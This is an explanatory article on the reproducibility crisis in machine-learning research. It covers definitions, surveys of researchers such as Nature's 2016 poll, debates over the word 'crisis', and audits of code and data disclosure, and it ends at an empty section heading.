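# The reproducibility crisis in machine learning research: causes, surveys of researchers, and remedies

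## What it means to reproduce a machine-learning result

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most research in the field is experimental. Researchers train a model (a program with many adjustable values) on one set of data, test it on data not used in training, and publish a score. Other people rely on that score when they choose a method, build on it, or apply it in medicine or the social sciences. Since about 2018, many researchers have spoken of a "reproducibility crisis" in machine learning. They mean that other people often cannot get the published scores again, or can get them but find that they do not support the paper's conclusions.

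Computational results ought to be easier to reproduce than results in other sciences. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, note that biologists and physicists experiment on the natural world, while computer scientists work mostly with machines that people designed and built. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, suggests that this expectation did some harm. Because digital computers are exact, the first scientists to run experiments on them paid little attention to programming errors, variation between systems, or how hard it would be to reconstruct a calculation even a few weeks later.

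### Four ways to do an experiment again

In a *repetition*, the original team reruns its own code on its own data. In a *reproduction*, other people rerun the experiment with the original code and data and compare the results. In an *independent reproduction*, other people rebuild the method from the paper without using the original code. A *replication* tests the same finding with new data or a changed set-up. An *artifact* is anything released with a paper that is needed to rerun the experiment, such as code, data, the trained model or configuration files.

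Authors use "reproduce" and "replicate" interchangeably, and Plesser traced how this happened. In the early 1990s the geophysicist Jon Claerbout used "reproducing" for running the same software on the same data, a check he thought a clerk could do. Writers who followed him used "replicating" for writing new software from the published description. Chemists and measurement scientists already used "reproducibility" to mean agreement between different laboratories. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, adopted the measurement scientists' usage. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) reports that the society swapped its definitions of "replicated" and "reproduced" to match the rest of science but did not change the old badges. A "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 therefore certifies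 the same thing as a "Results Reproduced" badge from 2021.

Machine-learning researchers are no more consistent in how they use these terms. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, reviewed 101 papers published since 2017 that described themselves as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability. Only 45.5% dealt mainly with any of the three as the ACM now defines them. The largest single group, 19.8%, dealt with how to decide which of two models is better. Raff and colleagues also define "adaptability" inconsistently. In their table, the original authors apply their code to new data, but in their text, a different team does this.

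| Term | Who | Code | Data | Raff and colleagues | ACM, since 2020 | Pineau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Same team | Same | Same | Repeatability | Repeatability | (no term) |
| Reproduction | Other people | Authors' | Authors' | Reproducibility | Reproducibility | Reproducible |
| Independent reproduction | Other people | Rebuilt | Usually the authors' | Replicability | Replicability | Robust |
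| Replication | Usually other people | Either | New data or changed set-up | Replicability | Replicability | Replicable, or generalisable if the code also changes |

Gundersen, in *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, objects that the usual definitions specify neither what the second experiment must involve nor what counts as getting the same result. Gundersen calls a result reproducible when independent researchers, working from whatever documentation the first team shared, reach the same conclusion. Repeating one's own work does not qualify. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2022), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, classify attempts by whether that documentation consists of text alone (R1), text and code (R2), text and data (R3), or all three (R4). More documentation makes an attempt easier but, in one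 respect, less informative. Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* that a rerun with everything shared is more likely to return the same numbers, but also repeats any errors in the original code or data. A team that succeeds from the text alone has shown that the finding holds when someone else writes the code.

Some reruns fit none of the standard terms. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat studies of commercial language models, whose weights are not released and which outsiders can use only through the owner's service. Neither ACM term applied, because the models had changed since the original studies and the released files were incomplete. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) describes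 reusing other people's code and data on different machines, which the researchers placed somewhere between reproduction and replication.

### From the data to the number

In an invented example, a team trains a neural network to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal and reports an accuracy of 94.0%. An older network, the *baseline* for comparison, gets 92.9%. A second team has the paper and the public photographs but no code. It rebuilds the new network and gets 92.8%. The two teams' scores differ because the first team made several reasonable choices that it did not mention, not because anyone cheated.

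The authors begin with 60,000 photographs. They train on 45,000, use 5,000 to choose settings and hold back 10,000 for the final test, from which they delete 200 blurred photographs. Pineau's NeurIPS lecture *Reproducible, Reusable, and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposed a checklist of what authors should disclose, including how they collected and divided the data and what they excluded. Readers also need to know how the authors prepared each image, for instance whether they cropped it or added altered copies to the training set.

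To rebuild the model, readers need the number, type and size of its layers, the starting values of its weights, and the training procedure. Small errors in these details matter. Gundersen and colleagues cite a case in which the documentation of Keras, a popular programming library, misdescribed how the library set the starting weights, and researchers who rebuilt a Keras model in another library, PyTorch, did not get the same results.

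The authors must then choose *hyperparameters*, the settings that a researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate, which governs how far the weights move at each step. For the animal classifier, they try 60 combinations on their new network and keep the best, which lowers the learning rate halfway through training. Their paper gives only the starting rate, so the second team holds it constant. Under Pineau's checklist, authors should report the range of values they tried, how they chose among them, and every value in the final run.

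Training also involves chance. A computer generates its random numbers by formula from a starting number, the *random seed*, and those numbers determine the network's initial weights and the order of the training photographs. The authors train with five seeds, get 92.7%, 93.0%, 93.1%, 93.3% and 93.4% on the full test set, and base their claim on the best run. Readers need the number of runs and all their scores, because selecting the best runs can make a method look better than it is. In an example from Pineau's slides, ten runs of a method looked unremarkable against a baseline, while the best three of the same ten seemed to beat it, with much less variation.

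Using the same seed does not guarantee the same result. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) treats bit-for-bit identical output as the natural expectation on deterministic machines, but warns that modern AI software and hardware can prevent it. Computers round their numbers, so A + B + C can differ slightly from C + B + A, and processors working in parallel do not always add in the same order. Differences that software and hardware cause even when the seed is fixed are called *implementation-level variance*. Readers therefore need to know the library versions and the type of processor. In the invented case, the two teams' machines differ, but the effect happens to cancel out.

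For the evaluation, readers must know the exact measure, the test images and the uncertainty. On 10,000 images a score near 94% carries a margin of about half a percentage point either way from the choice of images alone. The authors report a single figure without a margin. Undoing their choices one at a time accounts for the whole gap:

| Accuracy | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 94.0% | The authors' best run, without the 200 blurred images (9,212 of 9,800 right) |
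| 93.4% | The same run on all 10,000 images (9,340 right) |
| 93.1% | The average of the authors' five runs on all images |
| 92.8% | The average of five runs by the second team, with a constant learning rate |

Real papers involve many more choices where a reproduction can go wrong. Gundersen and colleagues collected 41 such choices from the literature and grouped them by study design, algorithm, implementation, data, evaluation and documentation. They concede that writing them all down can be impractical. The best argument for releasing code is that it records most of these choices without requiring researchers to guess which ones will matter.

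### Three complaints under one word

People who speak of a reproducibility crisis often don't say which problem they mean. One problem is that outsiders cannot rerun an experiment because the code is missing, the data are private or the training costs too much. Pineau and colleagues answered these objections when NeurIPS began asking authors for code in 2019. On cost, they replied that outsiders had reproduced both AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and BERT, a language model, within months of release. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both systems were famous and many groups had reason to try. A result may still be correct even if nobody can rerun the experiment. Pineau and colleagues leave open whether machine learning has a reproduction problem like other fields or is better described as having a reporting problem.

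A rerun can also work but give a different number, as with the animal classifier. Gundersen and colleagues call a result *outcome reproducible* if every test image receives the same label as before. It is *analysis reproducible* if the labels differ but the same analysis leads to the same conclusion, and *interpretation reproducible* if a different analysis, such as another measure of performance, still supports that conclusion. The second team's 92.8% shows that the result is not outcome reproducible. If the team also rebuilt the older network and it scored 91.6%, the new network would still win, by 1.2 points instead of the 1.1 originally claimed, and the finding would stand. If the older network scored 92.9%, the finding would fail. These cases look the same if one compares only the new network's score with the original. Gundersen and colleagues found this problem in a reproduction that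 Di Nunzio and Minzoni published in 2023. Its score differed from the original by almost two percentage points, and readers could not tell whether the original conclusion still held.

A result can be reproduced exactly and still support a wrong conclusion. Suppose the authors release everything, and a third team reproduces their scores of 94.0% for the new network and 92.9% for the older one. The team then reads the code and finds that the authors tried 60 combinations of settings for their own network and none for the older one. After the same search, the older network scores 94.1%, and the claimed advance disappears. Or the team might find that some test photographs are also in the training set. This is an example of *data leakage*, in which information from the test set, or information unavailable in real use, reaches the model during training and inflates its score. Raff and colleagues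 describe such work as reproducible in the strict sense but meaningless. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026), a paper by medical AI researchers, makes a similar distinction, noting that reproducing results under technically identical conditions does not guarantee reproducing them under conditions that are only conceptually the same.

In 2009, Chris Drummond argued for something close to giving up on collecting code and rebuilding every experiment, because a second experiment tests more the further it departs from the original. Plesser agrees with Drummond about terminology but holds that preserved artifacts are essential because they let others find the cause when a rerun fails. The example of the invented classifier supports Plesser. A team working from the paper alone could discover that the older network was stronger than reported, but would need the code to see why.

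### How the phrase reached machine learning

Concern about unreliable findings began in medicine. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, treated a field as a stream of hypotheses, with R true ones for every false one. If studies detect a true effect with probability 1 − β and mistake a false one for true with probability α, a claimed finding is true with probability (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α). With one true hypothesis for every ten false ones, an 80% chance of detection and the usual α of 5%, this probability is about 62%. If bias turns 30% of the analyses that should have found nothing into reported findings, it drops to about 20%. Ioannidis expected the most bias where methods were still experimental and researchers reported only their best results, and gave artificial intelligence as an example. In a reply with the same title, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed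 that false claims were more common than many suspected. But they found the proof partly circular, because its model weakens the evidence from each study so much that hardly any study could establish a finding. The formula also concerns tests of statistical significance, which machine-learning researchers seldom run, so the part of the paper that applies to their field is its warning about selective reporting.

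*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), by the Open Science Collaboration, repeated 100 published studies. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the originals and 36% of the repeats, and the effects in the repeats were on average half as large. Despite the title, these were replications, with new data. In 2016 Baker surveyed scientists of all fields for *Nature* about a "crisis", and in 2018 researchers applied the word to AI. Gundersen and colleagues credit Hutson's article in *Science* that year with the recognition of a crisis in the field, and Joelle Pineau gave keynote lectures on reproducibility at two leading conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. Pineau was largely asking whether a second team could get the same curve from the same program, whereas the psychologists had asked whether an effect would appear again in new people. Gundersen argued in the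 online magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that the crisis was real for AI too, but he had doubts about the word and wondered whether there could be such a thing as the "slight crisis" that *Nature* had offered as a survey answer.

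## What researchers say in surveys

### The *Nature* survey of 2016

The best-known evidence that scientists see a problem in their own work is still a survey that offered "slight crisis" as an answer. Monya Baker reported it in *1,500 scientists lift the lid on reproducibility* (2016), a news feature in Nature. The journal e-mailed a short online questionnaire to its readers and advertised it on affiliated websites and social media, and 1,576 researchers filled it in. Food Packaging Forum's *Reproducibility of science* lists them by field: 703 in biology, 236 in physics and engineering, 203 in medicine, 106 in chemistry, 95 in earth and environmental science, and 233 in other fields.

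On the main question, 52% saw a significant crisis, 38% a slight one and 3% none, while 7% did not know. *Should We Strive to Make Science Bias-Free?*, a philosopher's assessment of the debate, adds the first two figures, as most people do, to get 90%. That total is partly a result of the answers on offer. A respondent who saw a real problem, but one of the kind science has always had, could call it a slight crisis or say there was no crisis.

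The other famous figures come from a list of six experiences, to which respondents answered yes, no or "I can't remember". The experiences were trying and failing to reproduce one's own experiment or someone else's, publishing a successful or a failed attempt to reproduce another team's work, and trying but failing to publish either kind of attempt. More than 70% had failed to reproduce someone else's experiment, and more than half had failed to reproduce one of their own. According to a bulletin of EURETINA, a society of retina specialists, the share who had failed with other people's work ranged from over 60% in the earth sciences to over 85% in chemistry.

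Despite these failures, most respondents still trusted the published literature. Fewer than 31% thought that a failure to reproduce a result meant the result was probably wrong, and 73% thought that at least half of the papers in their own field were reproducible. Chemists reported the most failures, yet they and physicists had the most confidence in their literature, while medical researchers had some of the least. The share of researchers reporting failed attempts therefore doesn't measure how unreliable they believe their field to be. Chemists may try to repeat each other's work more often. Marcus Munafò, a biological psychologist whom Baker interviewed, said that failing to reproduce a result is a rite of passage for students.

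It can be hard to answer yes or no when asked whether you have failed to reproduce a result. The surgeon and cancer researcher who writes the medical blog Respectful Insolence once worked in a laboratory that tested angiostatin, a protein that stops tumours from growing blood vessels. The laboratory could not get effects as strong as those reported by the protein's discoverer, Judah Folkman. With Folkman's help, it learned that its own protein lost its shape too easily. After corrections the protein did slow tumours, but never as much as Folkman had reported. The blogger considers this a failure to reproduce the size of the effect, but not the effect itself.

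More than 60% of respondents to *Nature*'s survey blamed irreproducible results on pressure to publish and selective reporting. Fewer cited too little repetition within the original laboratory, poor supervision and low statistical power (too few observations to detect a real effect reliably). Scientifically Sound's *Reproducibility crisis* reports that nearly 90% wanted more robust experimental design, better statistics and better mentoring as remedies, and 80% thought funders and publishers should do more. A third said their own laboratories had taken concrete steps in the previous five years, most often by repeating the work, asking a colleague to repeat it, or writing down and standardising their methods. They named time and money as the obstacles. Laura Shankman, a postdoctoral researcher in Virginia, told *Nature* about a laboratory that paused new work to repeat its published experiments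 after several members left, and found that its members had come to follow different procedures.

Few respondents had tried to publish a replication, and fewer than 20% had ever heard from another researcher who could not reproduce their work. If more than 70% have failed to reproduce someone else's experiment, most of those failures must have gone unreported, both to the original researchers and to others about to try the same experiment.

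### How much the 70% can bear

*Nature* acknowledged that its survey probably attracted people who were already worried about reproducibility. Nobody knows how many readers saw the invitation and ignored it, so there is no response rate and no way to correct for those who didn't respond. The blog *Respectful Insolence* called the survey little more than an internet poll, but still took it as a sign that many scientists perceive a problem. *Reproducibility and replicability in research*, a survey of 452 professors in the United States and India, notes that the *Nature* survey had few responses from countries like India or from Africa.

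*Nature* told respondents what it meant by "reproduce", although some critics suppose it left them to decide for themselves. According to the editorial printed alongside Baker's article, the journal asked them to use the bench scientist's meaning, in which a second researcher follows the original methods and gets results close enough to support the original conclusions. This definition is loose because it does not specify how similar the results must be, and it covers both a rerun of the original materials and a fresh experiment built from the description. In the invented example of the animal classifier, where the second team got 92.8% instead of 94.0%, one respondent could report a failure to reproduce and another could report none.

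The larger difficulty is that the question covers a whole career. If one published result in ten cannot be reproduced, a researcher who has tried to reproduce twelve has a 28% chance of succeeding every time (0.9 to the twelfth power), so about 72% of such researchers would report a failure. If half of all results could not be reproduced, 75% of researchers who had made only two attempts would report one. Baker's "more than 70%" therefore fits a literature in which 10% of results fail about as well as one in which 50% do, because *Nature* did not ask how many attempts each respondent had made. A "no" is just as ambiguous, since it could come from someone who has never tried or someone who has always succeeded.

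The survey also probably included very few machine learning researchers. Computer science is not among the named fields, and *Nature*'s editors described most respondents as bench scientists. Some of the listed causes, such as variation between batches of a chemical, do not apply to computer experiments. Many machine learning papers open with Baker's figures, although these mainly describe biologists.

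### A poll with a sampling frame

Cobey, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research*, set out to ask similar questions of a sample they had chosen, rather than of self-selected respondents. They drew 400 journals at random from MEDLINE, the main index of medical literature, and collected the e-mail addresses of authors who had published in them in the year from October 2020. They reached 23,234 addresses, sent three reminders and received 1,630 usable answers, a response rate of 7%.

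| | *Nature*, 2016 | Cobey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,576, all fields | 1,630, biomedicine |
| Response rate | Unknown | 7% |
| Significant crisis | 52% (60% of those in medicine) | 27% |
| Slight crisis | 38% | 45% |
| Ever failed with someone else's work | More than 70% | 47% |
| Ever failed with own work | More than half | 23% |
| Ever contacted about a failure | Under 20% | 11% |

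Cobey and colleagues see no way to tell how much of the drop from 60% to 27% in medicine came from the eight years between the surveys and how much from the different recruitment. They therefore do not conclude that *Nature* had attracted researchers who were already worried. Their introduction gives the *Nature* total as 83%, but the 52% and 38% that make it up add to 90%. They kept the "slight crisis" option for comparison, although they call it a bit of an oxymoron.

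Part of the difference in reported failures must come from the wording. *Nature* asked about "experiments", and most bench scientists have had an experiment work one day and fail another. Cobey and colleagues asked about attempts to replicate a *published* study, which is a much stricter test. They also distinguished people who had never tried from people who had always succeeded. Of their respondents, 43% had never tried to replicate another team's study. Among the 880 who had, 724 (82%) had failed at least once. The figure of 47% for all respondents looks milder than Baker's mainly because it includes those who had never tried. For replications of their own published studies, 373 of 874 (43%) had failed at least once.

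With a response rate of 7%, the survey could easily have the same bias that troubled *Nature*. Cobey and colleagues tested for it by asking respondents whether they cared more about reproducibility than the average researcher in their field. The mean answer was 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to neutral, which Cobey and colleagues found somewhat reassuring. But this is weak evidence, because the question relies on respondents knowing how much their colleagues care, and people who care a great deal often have colleagues who do too.

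The two polls agree on causes and incentives. Pressure to publish was again the top-ranked cause, with 62% saying that it always or very often contributes. Most respondents believed that their institution would value a new study above a replication (67%) and that money for a replication would be harder to find (83%). Only 16% knew of any procedures at their institution for making research more reproducible. Even where these beliefs about employers and funders are mistaken, they matter if researchers act on what they expect to be rewarded for.

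### Is "crisis" the right word?

Daniele Fanelli, a methodologist at the London School of Economics, thought that respondents to the *Nature* survey were repeating a story that the evidence does not support. In *Is science really facing a reproducibility crisis*, Fanelli (2018) describes the story that a large and growing share of studies in all disciplines is unreliable because pressure to publish and similar problems are lowering the quality of research. Fanelli disputes both that the share is large and that it is growing.

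Between 1% and 2% of scientists admit in anonymous surveys to fabricating or falsifying data at least once. Many more admit to lesser faults, such as dropping awkward data points, but the share of papers affected seems to be much smaller than the share of scientists who have ever committed such faults. One analysis of the medical literature estimated a false discovery rate of 14%. Fanelli considers the results of replication projects either reassuring or inconclusive. A psychology project confirmed 10 of 13 findings, and an economics project confirmed at least 11 of 18. The Open Science Collaboration's low replication rate varied by subfield and depends on the definition of success.

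Fanelli also addresses Ioannidis's argument that most published findings are false. Fanelli says this would hold in psychology and neuroscience only if researchers tested hypotheses that were correct much less than half of the time, which seems unrealistic for ordinary research that builds on earlier work. Under Ioannidis's formula, if half of the tested hypotheses are true, 80% of positive findings would be true even in studies that detect a real effect only 20% of the time. If bias turned 30% of the analyses that should have found nothing into positive findings, 57% would still be true.

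On whether problems in research are growing, Fanelli reports that retractions have risen but the number per retracting journal has not, which suggests that more journals now retract papers. The rate of statistical errors in psychology papers has not risen. Scientists publish no more papers each than they did in the 1950s, after adjusting for the larger number of authors per paper. Researchers who publish more are, if anything, less likely to have a paper retracted. Fanelli prefers to speak of new opportunities and challenges because talk of a crisis may make young scientists cynical and give arguments to people hostile to science.

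Times Higher Education's *Claims that reproducibility crisis ‘overblown’ spark debate* (2018) collected replies. Christopher Chambers, a neuroscientist at Cardiff, also avoids the word "crisis", because it is emotional and starts arguments about labels, but said that most studies in the life and social sciences cannot be replicated, which Fanelli denies. Munafò thought it hard to know whether things had got worse and did not think it mattered much, since the incentives were bad either way. Malcolm MacLeod, a neurologist at Edinburgh, defended the word, which people had started using to get others to notice what was going wrong. MacLeod thought that dropping it altogether would invite complacency. *Respectful Insolence* had already taken a middle position in response to Baker, calling the problem chronic rather than acute and accepting the label if that was what it took to get something done.

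Much of this debate depends on whether a crisis has to be getting worse. Fanelli includes deterioration in the definition and shows that the evidence for it is poor. That is a fair criticism of people who claim a decline, but Munafò does not claim one. *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* uses the dictionary definition to defend the word, arguing that failed reproductions seriously threaten scientific progress. Fanelli and Chambers disagree more substantially about how many findings fail. Fanelli finds eleven successes out of eighteen reassuring, but someone who expected nearly all published experiments to work would focus on the seven failures.

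None of Fanelli's evidence comes from machine learning. Much of it concerns fraud, significance tests and retractions, which have little to do with that field's complaints about missing code and weak baselines. Both sides were arguing about laboratories, clinics and psychology departments, so their evidence doesn't show whether machine learning has a large or growing problem.

### What machine-learning researchers have told pollsters

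The oldest survey in the field was about code. It asked authors in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), a leading journal, whether the systems they had described were available, and about a third specifically said that they were not. *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning* (Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues, 2007) reports this result and then quotes the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby, who wrote in 2003 of "my informal survey" and of authors' relaxed attitude to reproducibility, so the survey was presumably his. Thimbleby included himself in the criticism, admitting that programmers tend not to keep anything like a laboratory notebook and then struggle to reconstruct what they did.

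Later authors have stated this finding more strongly. Gardner, Yang and colleagues (2018) write in *Enabling End-To-End Machine Learning Replicability* that roughly a third of authors *intentionally* withheld their implementations because sharing was optional and unrewarded, and because they were reluctant to publish messy code. Sonnenburg and colleagues say only that the systems were unavailable, for similar reasons. Failing to tidy code for release is different from deciding to withhold it, though either way readers cannot run the program. Sonnenburg and colleagues, who were arguing for a new journal section devoted to open-source software, also do not say how many authors answered.

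Victoria Stodden's *The Scientific Method in Practice* (2010) examined much more thoroughly why researchers do or don't share their code and data. From the 1,758 people registered for NIPS (now NeurIPS), Stodden kept the 1,008 with addresses at American universities, so that the same intellectual-property law would apply to everyone. After a pilot, Stodden sent the final questionnaire to 638 of them, asking about their most recent NIPS paper. Respondents rated a long list of factors, in random order, on a seven-point scale from a very strong influence to share to a very strong influence not to share, with separate ratings for code and data.

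Based on sociological theory, Stodden expected scientists to share only when it benefited them. The percentages below, from the slides of a later lecture (Stodden, 2017), show how many respondents gave each reason.

| Reason | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| *For sharing* | | |
| Encourage scientific advancement | 91% | 81% |
| Encourage sharing in others | 90% | 79% |
| Be a good community member | 86% | 79% |
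| Improve the calibre of research | 85% | 74% |
| Increase publicity | 85% | 73% |
| Set a standard for the field | 82% | 76% |
| Get others to work on the problem | 81% | 79% |
| Get feedback | 78% | 71% |
| Find collaborators | 71% | 71% |
| *Against sharing* | | |
| Time to document and clean up | 77% | 54% |

Stodden concluded that researchers share for the good of the community and withhold for private reasons. There is strong evidence for the second claim. Asked why they withhold code, 77% named the time it takes to tidy and document it and 52% the prospect of answering users' questions, and legal obstacles also ranked high. The evidence for the first claim is weaker, because publicity, which Stodden classes as a private motive, scored 85% as a reason for sharing code, one point below being a good community member. People also know which motives sound better on a questionnaire. One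 respondent was franker, calling data a "bargaining token" that experimenters trade for visibility and a say in how others interpret their results.

About 85% of Stodden's respondents said that they had some code or data publicly available on the web. This figure doesn't show how much they shared, because someone who had posted a single old dataset would give the same answer as someone who had posted everything. The sample also left out everyone at foreign universities and at companies, where much of the most expensive machine learning now happens.

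Joelle Pineau asked machine-learning researchers directly whether their field was in a crisis and presented the answers at ICML, another leading conference. Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur (2019), in *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning*, report that a majority agreed there was a significant crisis. They give neither the percentage nor the number of respondents, and they mention the poll only in passing in what they call a semi-humorous article. The poll is the closest machine-learning equivalent to Baker's headline result, but it is weak evidence on its own. Researchers had also been hearing about the *Nature* survey for two years, so a result similar to its 52% would be expected.

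In a 2020 study, Hung Viet Pham and colleagues surveyed 901 researchers and practitioners about implementation-level variance, which remains even when the seed is fixed. They found that 83.8% were unaware of any such variance or unsure about it. They also sampled papers from recent leading conferences on software engineering, AI and computer systems, and found that 19.5% (±3 percentage points) used several identical training runs to measure how much their results varied. Untermoser, in *ML Reproducibility Crisis*, cites both numbers as evidence that researchers neither know about the variance nor guard against it.

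The survey and the count of papers support the same conclusion, but they describe different groups. The 901 respondents include practitioners who may never have written a paper, and the papers come from people who may never have seen the questionnaire. Someone can also repeat a run for reasons unrelated to this kind of variance, or know about the variance but lack the computer time to repeat anything. The count of papers is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or candour. Pham and colleagues also trained networks repeatedly to measure the size of the variance, rather than awareness of it.

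All of these polls date from 2020 or earlier, before it became common to run experiments on commercial language models. The 2025 survey of professors in the United States and India is more recent, but it did not specifically sample machine learning researchers. People now publishing in the field could have better or worse attitudes than Stodden's respondents. Researchers can now ask a coding assistant to tidy up and document a program, which may ease the obstacle that 77% named.

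### From opinions to failure rates

A survey is the right way to find out what researchers believe. If most people who train neural networks have never heard that two runs with the same seed can differ, they will not think to check for it, and Pham and colleagues could have found out that they were unaware only by asking them. Stodden likewise had to ask researchers why they keep their code private, because an outsider cannot tell from missing code that its author dreaded a week of writing documentation.

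Xavier Bouthillier and Gaël Varoquaux surveyed researchers about the experimental methods behind their papers at NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020. Reports of this kind are more reliable than opinions on the state of the field, because authors know, or can look up, how they ran their experiments. But the answers still need checking against the papers and the code, since authors have an interest in appearing careful.

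Surveys are a poor way to measure how often published results fail to reproduce. *Knowledge and Attitudes Among Life Scientists Toward Reproducibility Within Journal Articles*, another survey from outside machine learning, acknowledges that respondents who tick a box may not have reproduced anything. The attempts people remember are also an unrepresentative sample of the literature. When Cobey and colleagues asked why respondents had replicated someone else's study, 158 wanted to verify the result, 59 were wary of it, 129 wanted to extend the research, and 23 needed a baseline or control for their own project. Choosing studies out of suspicion raises the failure rate among attempts, while choosing them to build on probably lowers it, since few people build on a result they doubt.

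A better question would ask each person whether their most recent replication attempt succeeded. Everyone would then count once, however long their career, and the answers would at least give the share of those attempts that succeeded. Cobey and colleagues came close by asking respondents about their latest replication, but they asked whether it had been published.

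## What audits of papers and code find

Auditors check a sample of papers directly instead of relying on anyone's memory. They list the details needed to rebuild an experiment and record whether each paper gives them. Because auditors run little or no code, one team can cover hundreds of papers, or tens of thousands if a language model reads them. However, an audit measures what a paper discloses, not whether its results are right. Yes-or-no marks also miss omissions that a paper gives no sign of. An auditor could tick "public data" for the invented animal classifier without learning that its authors had deleted 200 blurred photographs.

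### The 400-paper audit of 2018

Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, checked how well 400 papers documented their method, data and experiments. The papers came from two editions each of AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences, between 2013 and 2016. The *method* items were the problem, the goal, the research question and pseudocode. The *data* items were the training, validation and test sets and the model's outputs. The *experiment* items were the hypothesis, the code, the settings, the hardware and the software versions.

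No paper documented every item on the list, and each group of papers documented between 20% and 30% of the items. Scores were highest when only the description of the method counted, lower when the data was included, and lower again when the experiment was added. One of the six summary scores rose significantly over the period and the others did not change, which is thin support for the prediction that documentation was improving. The low scores also partly reflect how the field writes, since papers lost marks for not stating a hypothesis even though nobody needs it to rerun the program.

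### Disclosure from 2014 to 2024

Three hundred of those 400 papers turn up again in a much larger audit. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, covered the main-conference papers at AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS from 2014 to 2024. There were 56,800 of them, and 52,328 reported experiments. For each paper they recorded seven yes-or-no variables:

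- a link to the code
- use of a public dataset
- how the authors divided the data
- pseudocode
- the hardware
- the software packages, with version numbers
- the set-up of the experiment

Coakley and colleagues converted every paper to plain text and sent it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, with instructions and examples for each variable. The model returned an answer and a supporting quotation from the paper. The researchers had refined the instructions on the 400 papers that Gundersen and Kjensmo marked by hand. To check the model, they then marked 160 randomly chosen papers themselves and compared the results. For most variables the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its "yes" answers that were right with the share of true cases it found, was above 90%. It was lowest, at about 80%, for software versions and how the data were divided.

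| Share of papers with experiments | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to code | 13% | 69% |
| Public dataset | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| Five or more of the seven variables | 8% | 43% |
| All seven | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The change is too large to have come from errors of the size found in the 160-paper check. But the marking was generous, since a link counted as open code even if it was broken, and a fragment counted the same as a complete repository. Coakley and colleagues also had to drop one of the 2018 variables, whether authors had released the code for their *experiments* as well as for their method, because nearly all of the 400 hand-marked papers had the same value, leaving too few with the other value to test the model.

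### From disclosure to an estimated success rate

In this audit, Coakley and colleagues estimated that the reproducibility of AI research rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, without rerunning any of the 56,800 papers. They took their success rates from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024), a study that tried to reproduce 22 highly cited papers. It succeeded, at least in part, with 86% of the papers that came with code and data and 33% of those that came with data alone. The estimate is therefore 0.86*a* + 0.33*b*, where *a* is the share of papers with both code and data and *b* is the share with public data only.

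| | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Code and public data | 11% × 0.86 = 9.5% | 64% × 0.86 = 55.0% |
| Public data only | 57% × 0.33 = 18.8% | 27% × 0.33 = 8.9% |
| No public data | 32%, counted as zero | 9%, counted as zero |
| Estimate | 28% | 64% |

(That 64% of papers shared both and that the estimate is also 64% is a coincidence.)

Because the two rates are fixed, the estimated rise comes entirely from the rise in sharing. The estimate therefore adds no evidence beyond the disclosure table that more results hold up.

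These rates are uncertain because the samples are small: the 86% is six papers out of seven, and the 33% is five out of fifteen. A 95% interval runs from about 49% to 97% for the first and from about 15% to 58% for the second. The figure for 2024 would be 35% with both rates at the bottom of their intervals and 78% with both at the top. The papers were among the ten most cited from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, and the team had set aside eight others because it could not get the data or hardware. Rates from older, highly cited papers that the team had the resources to test may not apply to an average paper from 2024. The team also counted partial successes as successes.

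The researchers who shared code in 2014 may also have been more careful than most. If so, part of the 86% reflects their care, and the rate would fall as sharing became routine. Coakley and colleagues call their estimate highly uncertain and say they used these rates because they found nothing better. Outsiders probably have a better chance of reproducing the average paper now than ten years ago, but the 64% is not a measured success rate.

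The five conferences published about ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so even on this estimate, the number of experimental papers that outsiders could not reproduce rose from about 800 to about 4,000 a year.

### The rise began before checklists

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist for authors in 2019, followed by AAAI and IJCAI in 2021 and ICML in 2023. ICLR began inviting an optional reproducibility statement in 2022. Coakley and colleagues fitted separate trend lines to each measure of disclosure for the years before and after its conference made this change. If the checklists had sped up disclosure, the later line should usually be steeper, but it was steeper in 15 of 35 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Code sharing across all five conferences was already rising by 4.2 percentage points a year before 2019.

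The results for NeurIPS alone are more favourable to checklists. Five of its seven trends steepened, against ten of 28 at the other four conferences, and it has the longest period of data after a checklist was introduced. The share of its papers naming their hardware rose 11.7 points a year after 2019, against 0.8 before. But the two most important trends, links to code (5.0 points a year before, 4.9 after) and public datasets, did not steepen. ICML has only two years of data after its checklist, so its later trend is a line through two points. The test would also miss the effect of a checklist that only kept an existing rise going. The move to open code began before the checklists, so they cannot have started it.

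### Why counts of released code disagree

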